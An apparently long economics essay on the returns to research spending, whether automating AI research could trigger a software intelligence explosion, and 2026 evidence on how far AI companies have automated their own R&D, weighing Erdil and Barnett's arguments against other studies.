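Jones and Summers estimate what society gets back from research, using a thought experiment. Suppose a country stopped all innovation for one year and then carried on with exactly the same projects. It would save one year's research spending, but it would reach every later level of productivity a year late. The ratio of benefits to costs is

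$$\rho = \frac{g/r}{x/y}$$

where $g$ is growth in income per person, $r$ is the discount rate and $x/y$ is the share of GDP that goes to research. (This $r$ is not the returns to research from earlier sections.) With growth of 1.8 percent, a discount rate of 5 percent and research spending of 2.7 percent of GDP, each dollar of research yields $13.30 in benefits. As a yearly rate of return, that is 67 percent.

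This baseline assumes that all growth came from research, so it can't be used to estimate how much did. Jones and Summers then adjust it for several things it leaves out.

| Adjustment | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| None | $13.30 |
| Benefits arrive after 6.5 years on average | $9.60 |
| New ideas also require net private investment | $5.30 |
| Official statistics understate growth by 0.65 points a year | $18.10 |

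They settle on about $5 as a conservative estimate. Counting longer lives would raise the estimate, possibly by a lot. By one estimate they cite, rising life expectancy has been worth more to Americans than all the measured growth in consumption. Almost none of that value shows up in GDP, so a cure for cancer could be worth far more than its effect on output.

If research produced only 20 percent of growth, as in Erdil and Barnett's accounting, each dollar spent on it would still return about $2.70 by the same method, or $1.90 with the 6.5-year delay. So research can be a small part of past growth and still be a very good investment, because the economy spends so little on it.

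Matt Clancy, an economist who writes about innovation, finds the thought experiment compelling but wants to check it against data. His *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* adds that the experiment lumps all research together, so it can't show whether government research does better or worse than average. Fieldhouse and Mertens find that it does much better, with a yearly return of 140 to 210 percent on civilian government R&D. The 2023 abstract of *The Returns to Government R&D* gave 150 to 300 percent. For private R&D, they cite a return of 55 percent from Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), a study of US firms that used changes in tax incentives to isolate the effect of research. That figure includes what the investing firm earns. If the firm earns about 25 percent, spillovers make up the other 30, which is what the Bureau assumes. The 0.2 points for private R&D therefore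 look about right. Estimates for government research are much less settled, as the Bureau's technical note put the return on public R&D at only 10 percent.

### Where the next AI worker adds most

A past average doesn't show how much a large increase in research would add. Erdil and Barnett's elasticity of 0.12 is consistent with the growth accounting, in which research contributed 0.52 percentage points a year while the stock of private R&D grew by 4.7 percent a year, a ratio of 0.11. They also concede that the parameters of Bloom and colleagues imply an elasticity of about 0.3, half that of labour. But these elasticities compare equal percentage increases in research and labour, and 1 percent more research takes far fewer workers than 1 percent more labour.

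Suppose an economy has 1,000 production workers and 50 researchers, which matches the 20-to-1 ratio in spending if everyone earns the same. If we add AI workers exactly as good as people, either all in production or all in research, and hold capital fixed, output rises by these factors.

| AI workers added | All in production | All in research, elasticity 0.12 | All in research, elasticity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
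| 50 | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 16 | 2.5 | 9.8 |

The first 50 AI workers add between three and eight times as much in research as in production, even though research has the lower elasticity in both cases. At 100 AI workers for every production worker, AI workers add much more in production, and the gap would widen if capital grew to match. Research also takes years to raise output, and the bottom row applies these elasticities far outside the range of the data used to estimate them.

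If a society could divide a very large AI workforce freely between research and other work, and elasticities stayed the same, it would get the most output by putting a sixth of the workers in research at an elasticity of 0.12, or a third at 0.3. Today's share in this example is about a twentieth. Erdil and Barnett are therefore probably right that most AI workers would do something other than research, but by their own numbers, research should get a much larger share than it does now.

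### Revenue, output and acceleration

The "value" in the essay's title could mean AI companies' revenue, extra economic output, or accelerating growth, and the evidence is different for each.

Erdil and Barnett have a strong case on revenue. Customers pay for benefits they can keep, and much of the benefit from research goes to others. In the official figures, firms that paid for private R&D received only about 40 percent of its measured contribution (0.13 of 0.33 points). Ordinary wages also add up to a far larger market than researchers' salaries. Research might still be automated early, because if the first capable AI workers are expensive to run, companies will use them where salaries are highest, and AI researchers are among the best-paid employees. Revenue is also a poor guide to what society would lose without automated research, since most of that loss would fall on people who never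 paid for it.

How much automating research would raise output depends on how many AI workers there are and what kind of research they do. An average over all R&D combines fields with very different returns. In the model of Davidson and colleagues, returns are about 5 for chip research and 0.32 for general research. A government that cares more about power than GDP might automate chip design, cyber defence and weapons research first, even if automating shops and offices would make its citizens richer.

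Shares of past growth are least useful for predicting whether growth would accelerate. Capital deepening contributed almost half of labour productivity growth in the official accounts, but more capital alone cannot sustain growth. AI workers would remove that limit, but growth would keep accelerating only if technology kept improving. Erdil and Barnett expect that improvement to come largely from learning by doing and other channels outside R&D, which would expand along with the economy.

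This relies heavily on the part of TFP growth that economists understand least. It also fits poorly with Erdil's earlier work with Besiroglu, which used returns to research of 0.32. With returns of only 0.12, an explosion would need an exponent above 0.88, rather than 0.68, on the inputs that investment can increase, unless learning by doing makes up the difference. It may well do so if most learning is like that at the Horndal ironworks, but if most is like that in aircraft manufacturing, each round of learning will run out unless people or AI keep designing new products.

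## Whether automated AI research would speed itself up

Improving AI software could speed up further improvements, because AI could do the research. If a company makes its AI twice as efficient, its existing chips can run twice as many copies of the AI to search for the next improvement. Researchers call it a software intelligence explosion if this loop keeps accelerating without any new chips. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), each round of improvement could be quick because a company can put improved AI back to work almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

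### A run of the loop

The loop accelerates only if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the amount of research needed for each doubling of software efficiency. With returns to research of $r$, each doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the one before, while the number of AI researchers doubles. If $r$ is 2, the next doubling takes 1.4 times as much research, which twice as many researchers finish in 0.7 times as long. If $r$ is 0.8, it takes 2.4 times as much research and 1.2 times as long. The table assumes that AI does all the research, that only research effort matters, and that the first doubling takes a year.

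| Returns to research | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 months | 3 months | 0.5 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 7.6 months | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | 24 months | 57 months | 25 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. Progress accelerates if returns to research are above 1 and slows if they are below 1, but when returns are close to 1, the difference takes years to show.

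A fading loop can also start very fast. If automation gave the company ten times as many researchers on the first day, and they worked ten times as fast as the original team, even the case in the bottom row would take only 2.5 years. It would probably take longer, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish, as Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

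### Estimates of the returns

The usual method is to count how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Researchers have tried this with several kinds of software and several measures of effort.

| Evidence | Returns | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engines (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| OpenAI's staff and computing (Ho and Whitfill) | 0.96 | none given |
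| Cost of running AI, and laboratory staff (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision (Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, counting papers (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, counting papers (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the language-model range lies entirely above 1, and it depends on a poor measure of effort. Ho and Whitfill counted published papers on language processing and deep learning, which leaves out ideas from other fields. Language models use residual connections, for example, which owe much to computer vision research.

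The OpenAI figure comes from data that Ho and Whitfill collected for 2022 to 2025. The company's computing budget grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. With computing weighted at two thirds, research effort doubled 1.66 times a year and software efficiency doubled 1.59 times, so returns were about 0.96. This measure omits academic research that OpenAI used, which probably grew more slowly than OpenAI did, so including it would raise the estimate.

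The newest estimate, from October 2026, is by Karthik Tadepalli of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who puts returns at 1.07. He mainly measures how fast the computing needed to run AI at a given level of performance has fallen, because that determines how many AI researchers a chip can support. He pools four sources that disagree widely. The lowest includes only improvements that help equally at any scale, which made AI just 2.6 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Using that source alone would give returns of about 0.1. Tadepalli also counts only staff as research effort. His estimate would fall to 0.8 if he used Ho and Whitfill's measure, which includes computing.

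He also drops the assumption that AI does all the research. If people still do some essential tasks, the loop accelerates only if AI also takes over those tasks fast enough. To estimate that speed, he uses METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. From the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, he calculates that each doubling automates 60 percent of the research work left to people, with a range of about 30 to 73 percent. Real research projects may be much longer than test tasks, so this is the more speculative half of his model.

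Both conditions hold in 49 percent of his simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The figure mostly reflects uncertainty about software efficiency, and the model leaves out the chips needed for experiments.

### If experiments need chips

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, because they do it by training and running models. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing makes up about two thirds of research effort. If research labor grows but the supply of chips stays fixed, the returns that determine whether research speeds itself up are a third of the figures in the table. Their highest estimate falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and the OpenAI figure falls to 0.32.

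That calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between thinking and computing. Erdil and Barnett think it is probably lower. They cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing, and argue that at this value a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. They don't show the calculation, but a simple version supports them. Suppose thinking and computing matter equally at the start. One percent more thinking then speeds up research by 0.5 percent, so progress accelerates only if returns exceed 2. Once software is ten times as efficient, 1 percent more thinking adds only 0.27 percent, and returns would have to exceed 3.7. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 4 for returns, so only values near the top would keep progress accelerating past a tenfold gain. With lower returns,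 software would still improve after that, but more and more slowly.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the four-sector model, replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. He calculates how much faster software could improve than it does today if a company had unlimited AI researchers but no additional chips. The table converts his figures to elasticities, again with equal weights.

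| Elasticity between thinking and computing | Fastest possible progress (today = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 1 | no limit |

Small differences in elasticity change the limit greatly, and Davidson doubts that factory data can settle them. Those data typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes about twofold, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also describe the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best at their company. At an elasticity of 0.71, even an unlimited number of geniuses could not speed up progress by more than that, which seems too low a limit, though eight guesses are weak evidence.

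A better argument is that experiments need less computing when algorithms are more efficient, so a company can run more of them on the same chips. A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models count. Davidson points out that the world's capacity for such experiments has shrunk over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips, yet progress did not slow down. This evidence at least comes from AI itself, though the number of researchers and the computing available for smaller experiments both grew over the same period and may have made up for the loss.

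Davidson puts the elasticity between 0.83 and 1. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software progress alone could add the equivalent of 100,000 times as much training compute in under a year. But even at an elasticity of 1, Ho and Whitfill's threefold reduction applies. So his case requires either that returns are higher than they found or that AI researchers' growing intelligence matters more than their growing numbers.

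Direct measurement has not resolved the dispute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on AI companies to estimate how easily research labor can substitute for computing power. In their baseline model, it substitutes easily. When they account for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity of substitution falls to about zero, which means extra researchers are of little use without extra chips.

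A fixed supply of chips could also limit what better algorithms achieve. Much past software progress helped mainly in larger training runs, which suggests that a company with no new chips would benefit less from the next discovery. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another explanation, that companies looked for algorithms suited to large runs because they expected to keep buying chips. If the supply stopped growing, they might look for and find different algorithms.

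### The strength of the loop so far

In that paper, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists set out what to measure. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score, and multiply three quantities:

- the returns to research, which they put at about 1
- the extra research effort that comes from one more point on the index
- the points gained from more efficient software, about 7 for each tripling of efficiency

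The loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. If returns are 1, the 7 points gained by tripling efficiency would have to triple research effort in turn. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each point would need to increase research effort by about 15 percent.

They compare this with the productivity gain between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies of the earlier period found no clear benefit to engineers. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded, so the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be.

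Even this is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is an overestimate. Research also needs computing, so making engineers four times as productive speeds it up by less than four times. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would amount to only 2 to 4 percent per point. Anthropic engineers merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of progress.

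However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If productivity had risen from twofold to fourfold over the last four points, the gain would be 19 percent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows that the company values AI's help, but research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes. Unless software progress has sped up to match, the returns to research are now below 1.

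In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper lists data that would narrow the uncertainty:

- how much computing companies have used to train models since 2024, which would show how fast their software is improving
- how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers
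- what share of technical advances AI produces

It also suggests asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both. That would be an easy way to learn about the elasticity that Davidson and Epoch AI disagree about.

The work AI agents have done on their own suggests that progress would come in bursts rather than accelerate steadily. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that quickly picks every apple it can reach. If it can reach 40 percent of the remaining apples, running it for longer never gets the other 60 percent. Each new AI model reaches higher and brings another burst of progress, after which people have to do the harder work until the next model arrives.

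Some evidence comes from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Over 77 successive records, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Muon, a new training method invented by humans, saved 21 percent, while two improvements by AI systems saved about 1 percent each. In another project, an agent tried about 700 changes over two days and found some 20 that together made training about 11 percent faster. Cunningham and Shetty estimated in spring 2026 that agents could improve well-studied algorithms by as much as a professional would in a week or a month (their post gives both figures). Newer models may be able to do more. For AI research to keep speeding itself up, each time the length of task that agents can handle doubles, the resulting improvements must more than double it again in the next model.

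Forecasters differ widely about when that might happen. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave 8 percent. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is far more confident. The title of its November 2026 update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), puts the intelligence explosion in 2027.

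### From better AI to more output

The table shows how much a thousandfold improvement in software would raise output if AI did a fixed share of production tasks and the economy gained no chips, workers or other capital. The results for an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 1 come from the production equation of Davidson and colleagues, and the results for an elasticity of 0.5 come from the free-task formula.

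| Share of production tasks done by AI | Output at an elasticity of 1 | Output at an elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.09 times | 1.01 times |
| 10% | 1.5 times | 1.06 times |
| 25% | 2.8 times | 1.18 times |
| 50% | 7.9 times | 1.43 times |

At the lower elasticity, a software explosion that left AI doing a tenth of production tasks would produce a one-time gain in output of about 6 percent, or around three years of ordinary US growth per person.

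The loop could add far more by speeding up the arrival of AI that can do new tasks. In Sytsma's median run, when self-replicating agents that can do any job arrived a year earlier, the gain was worth about 40 percent of a year's GDP, on top of the growth that would have happened anyway.

An AI that becomes excellent at AI research may not become equally good at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. A company can check within hours whether a change makes training faster, so AI gets plenty of practice at such tasks, but it's much harder to check whether a hospital is better run. Software, mathematics and parts of chemistry could therefore advance very fast while most of the economy changed slowly.

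AI companies would also have to divide their chips between research and customers, since a chip running an AI researcher can't serve a customer at the same time. Ho and Whitfill warn that companies might put research first, in which case AI could improve rapidly before most of the world noticed. Economic output would then lag behind AI's abilities until the companies released the new systems and other firms reorganised their work around them.

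*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) nevertheless predicts that faster technological progress would lead to explosive industrial expansion, and argues that a lag of a few years between research and new technology would delay rapid progress but not prevent it. This is plausible if AI can also design robots and help build factories. Erdil and Barnett add that once a shortage of chips limits experiments, AI could speed up chip production only by working throughout the semiconductor industry, and probably in its suppliers' industries too. The feedback loop would then depend on automating production as well as research.

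## Whether automating research takes general, autonomous AI

Erdil and Barnett also argue that an AI able to do a researcher's whole job could do most other jobs too. If they are right, a society could not give up automated researchers and keep automated accountants and electricians, because the same AI could do all three jobs.

### The tasks in a research job

Erdil and Barnett's evidence comes from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation and rates their importance. They asked whether abstract reasoning alone would be enough for each of 14 tasks of medical scientists. They count any purely linguistic, logical or mathematical skill as abstract reasoning, including coding and writing reports.

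They judged it enough for 6 of the 14 tasks: standardising drug dosages, teaching, writing papers, applying for grants, conferring with health departments and advising physicians. The other eight include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples, using electron microscopes, and planning and directing studies. The six include only one of the five most important tasks. Weighting the tasks by importance changes their share only slightly, from 43 percent to 40 percent.

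Erdil and Barnett then had the language model GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations by whether they need only abstract reasoning, complex computer use, or somebody physically present. They conclude that much of research involves physical work or long, complicated projects. To take over all of it, an AI would have to operate ordinary software, coordinate with colleagues, keep long projects on course and carry out experiments. They predict that by the time AI can do all this, it will already have automated a large share of ordinary jobs.

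The labels are good evidence that a system that only reasons and writes could not replace a medical scientist, but they don't support much more than that. Some are debatable. For example, conferring with health departments about safety standards counts as abstract reasoning, while planning a study doesn't. GPT-4.5's labels are a language model's guesses about what language models can do. A task list also describes how people organise the work today. If an AI planned the studies and interpreted the results while technicians handled the samples, a laboratory might need far fewer scientists even though most of the listed tasks still needed a person.

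The labels cover only research occupations, so they don't provide the evidence needed for the prediction about ordinary jobs. Many ordinary jobs are physical too, and a roofer's tasks would fall further short of the abstract-reasoning test than a medical scientist's. But the labels do suggest that laboratory science is unlikely to be fully automated in isolation, because a robot that could do everything at a biology bench could probably do a lot of other manual work.

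### Research done on computers

People do nearly all AI research at a computer, apart from making and installing the chips, so AI companies could automate it without waiting for robots.

The 2025 essay *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts that AI companies will automate their own research before other jobs. It argues that every serious AI company is trying to do this, and for now is interested in automating other jobs mainly to make money. AI research would therefore become automated steadily, while teachers and novelists would see little change for a while and then a lot at once. Erdil and Barnett expected companies to make more money from AI that does ordinary office work than from AI that does research.

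The AI companies' self-reported figures for 2026 fit the essay better. The table combines numbers from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, which reports on a new Anthropic index.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's merged code written by its AI, Claude, in May 2026 | over 80% |
| Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads", August 2026 | 26% |
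| The same, where Claude leads or collaborates | over 90% |
| Agent running time per hour of human work in OpenAI's research organisation, August 2026 | 3.1 hours |
| OpenAI agents' successful 4–8 hour tasks in which a person had to step in | over half |

The second and third rows use Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "leads" level, one below the top, Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint, the share at this level was under 1 percent in February, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* gives 1 percent in March. At the top level, an AI would find a problem, work out a solution, test it and put it into use without human involvement. Anthropic found no such work in any area it measured.

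OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning.

These figures are better evidence of how much the companies use AI than of how much it achieves. Anthropic rated its own work from Slack messages and other internal documents. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded, and an agent can run for three hours without producing anything useful. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that capability benchmarks may not reflect automation in practice either. One of the measures they propose is capital's share of spending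 on AI research, which would be harder to inflate because a company has little reason to keep paying for agents that don't help. OpenAI's median researcher now uses more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices it charges customers, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. The company's own costs are presumably lower, but few employers could justify this much AI use for a shop assistant.

One of the few outside checks is METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk* (2026), which examined Anthropic's argument that the danger from automated research was very low. METR would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report, but it accepted the conclusion because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 was incapable of research and development in key domains. Anthropic has released several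 stronger models since then.

### Where agents still need people

Agents do best when someone has already defined success. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 its best model achieved a threefold speedup, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

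In a larger experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, which took 800 hours of combined running time and cost about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

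Anthropic also tested judgement directly, using 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point and had another copy of Claude decide whose next step was better. Mythos Preview beat the person 64 percent of the time. On 127 moments at which the person had made a good choice, Anthropic's models won only about 20 percent of the time. If nine in ten of a researcher's decisions were good, these rates would give the model the better idea about a quarter of the time, which would make it useful to consult but a poor replacement for the researcher.

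In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how an AI agent does research without human direction. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model have changed. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 for its own running costs, plus computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

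They rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, which surprised the study's collaborators. Of the eleven who answered a question about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The research decisions were much worse. Both agents began with ideas like the ones the human authors had first tried, then dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. An AI reviewer in the set-up never recommended acceptance and raised many of the criticisms that the human experts made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, though both finished with more than half their money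 unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers were co-authors of the study who knew that an AI had written the submissions. The study's core team includes people known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. Kirgis and colleagues disclose these problems and have released the reviews, along with the logs for the paper that is now public. They also repeated one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's agent software. It found better data but made most of the same mistakes, and it used up its whole budget in just over two days. A newer model might do better, but the original scores were so low that reviewer bias is unlikely to explain them.

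The abilities that AI still lacks for AI research are also needed in other jobs. Project managers and architects, for example, must know when a result is good enough, abandon a plan that has failed, pace a week's work and remember instructions. This supports Erdil and Barnett's view that an AI able to replace researchers outright would be able to do much other work. But AI companies might teach these skills only in the setting of AI research, where they have plenty of records of researchers' work, and the skills might then not carry over to jobs such as architecture.

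A reliable AI judge of research quality could speed up the automation of research, because a company could use its judgments to train agents. Kirgis and colleagues cannot tell whether their AI reviewer was reliable. Both papers it reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejects every paper would have looked just as accurate.

### Faster research without automated researchers

A company can use AI to speed up research long before it can replace the researchers. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* lists jobs that take up much of a researcher's time and that companies know how to train AI to do, such as turning instructions into code, running experiments, spotting odd results and alerting people when a run goes wrong. An AI could do all of these without choosing its own research questions.

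Anthropic makes a similar argument. It says that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that deciding what to work on is a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share is 8% and AI does everything else instantly, each person can direct 12.5 times as many projects. Research would speed up by less, because experiments need chips. If computing makes up two thirds of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, and no chips are added, research would be about 2.3 times as fast. People also have to check the work, and Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck.

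Erdil and Barnett pointed out in 2025 that software libraries, AI coding tools and better laboratory equipment had already automated much of research without dramatic acceleration. They took this as a sign of strong bottlenecks within research. Automation in 2026 goes much further, but the same reasoning applies to the work still left to people.

The importance of automating the last few percent of research depends on the goal. Supervised AI could provide a valuable 2.3-fold speedup in AI research. But in the model of Davidson and colleagues, a software explosion with no help from the rest of the economy requires AI to do nearly all of the research, so even a small fixed share of human direction might prevent it.

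### Which jobs AI has reached first

In July 2026, about 22 percent of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI in at least one business function. This figure understates the contrast with AI companies, because it includes firms that only use a chatbot to draft letters, and every AI company would meet that standard. Anthropic's 26 percent instead measures the share of the work that Claude leads.

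So far, AI companies have automated their own research much more deeply than most firms have automated anything. This counts against Erdil and Barnett's expectation that automation would spread widely through ordinary work while research lagged behind. It doesn't refute their prediction that ordinary jobs would go before AI *fully* took over research, because AI has fully taken over neither.

Programming complicates the comparison because it is both an ordinary job and a large part of AI research. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that show signs of AI agent use has more than doubled since late 2025, and most programmers who use agents do not work on AI. A company that only wanted to sell software to businesses might have built much the same coding agents.

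Within computer work, the order matches Erdil and Barnett's prediction more closely. In an experiment before the NeurIPS study, some of the same researchers had an agent build and release an iPhone app by itself. The agent used an older model than the one that later failed at research. Building an app is a complete piece of ordinary commercial work, and checking whether an app works is easier than judging whether a research result is worth having.

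Laboratory science is even further from full automation, because experiments require physical work as well as judgement. Specialised systems such as protein-structure predictors can speed up individual steps, but scientists still have to do the rest.

### Services, tools and agents

Even if automating research takes a wide range of abilities, one system doesn't need to have them all. K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that many limited services could together do anything a general AI could. One service might translate contracts, another might design circuits, and others would build new services as needed. Each would have a defined task and limited time and computing power. A society could then have general capability without building a single agent that pursues its own long-term goals.

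This argument separates generality from autonomy, but it doesn't separate either from AI research. In Drexler's account, the collection of services becomes general because it can develop new services, and that development is itself automated AI research. People would still decide what the research was for. General capability without automated AI research would require a different design.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen had already argued, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), that tools would lose out to agents. He expected firms that let AI act on its own to beat firms that don't, because a system that needs a person to approve every step can go no faster than that person. He also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and when to look something up, and these choices improve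 its answers as well as its actions.

Anthropic's history fits the commercial argument. Its engineers' code output was flat from 2021 to 2024, when Claude could at most suggest code for them to copy. Output began to climb in 2025, once Claude could run code itself, and climbed faster in 2026 as Claude worked for longer without help. Anthropic also found that the longest 0.1 percent of uninterrupted work stretches in its coding product grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Most other stretches hardly changed in length, which Anthropic attributes to the many new users, who give Claude less freedom than experienced users do.

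Agents have not displaced tools, though. In just over half of the conversations in Anthropic's economic index for January 2026, Claude assisted a user who stayed involved, while businesses that had built Claude into their own software mostly had it complete tasks on its own. In open-ended research, removing the person has so far made the work worse. Gwern's commercial argument rests on the assumption that the person mainly slows the system down, which for now is true of writing code but not of deciding which experiment is worth running.

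Neither writer quite foresaw a single general model serving as both tool and agent. Drexler expected general capability to come from many specialised systems, but companies trained single models on a vast range of text. People use these models in a way that is closer to his description. An agent in the NeurIPS study could hand work to subagents, and its AI reviewer was a subagent that received only the finished paper and a review form. This reviewer was a limited service of the kind Drexler described, but it ran on a general model.

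If a model can work as either a tool or an agent, its role depends on the software around it and the permissions it has. Kirgis and colleagues turned a commercially available model into a six-day research agent with OpenClaw, a free program that works with models from several companies. A developer that wants to sell such a model only as a tool therefore has to control how customers connect it to other software.

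Developers can also restrict what a general model does for its users. Kirgis and colleagues report that they could not use Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, to run their projects because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. A company can therefore offer a broadly capable model to the public while withholding some of its ability to help with AI research. But the boundary is hard to draw, since the same team had Fable 5 rewrite the software around their research agent, which was both ordinary programming and an attempt to improve an AI system.

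## Measured gains from AI tools in ordinary work and in science

Most AI in use today helps a person who stays in charge of the work, so studies of it come closest to measuring how much tool AI adds to economic growth. They typically find that people get 15 to 50 percent more done at a given task. The gain in finished products is much smaller, and economists' forecasts based on similar trials range from 0.07 to about 1 percentage point of extra productivity growth a year.

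### From task savings to national output

Economists usually convert task savings into a national figure with Hulten's theorem, in which the gain in TFP equals the affected tasks' share of GDP multiplied by the percentage fall in their cost. If firms spend 2 percent of GDP on processing invoices and AI halves that cost, TFP rises by 1 percent, because the people and machines no longer needed for invoices can produce something else. The theorem is exact only for small changes. After a large fall in cost, the gain also depends on the elasticity of substitution, as in the free-task formula.

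The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu applied the theorem to AI in a 2024 paper, later published as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula and got a gain almost ten times as large.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks that AI could affect | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 50% |
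| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs in those tasks | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years (the product) | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

The largest difference is in the first row. Acemoglu's figure comes from a study of which tasks a language model could make much faster. Aghion and Bunel prefer a study of the abilities each job requires, but it gives a share of tasks, so they have to assume the share of GDP is similar.

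Aghion and Bunel have the better case on the second row. The 23 percent comes from research on computer vision at the prices of the time, and using it for a ten-year forecast assumes AI won't get cheaper over the decade. Aghion and Bunel instead assume computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, which raises the share to about 50 percent. That change alone would double Acemoglu's estimate to 0.15 percentage points a year.

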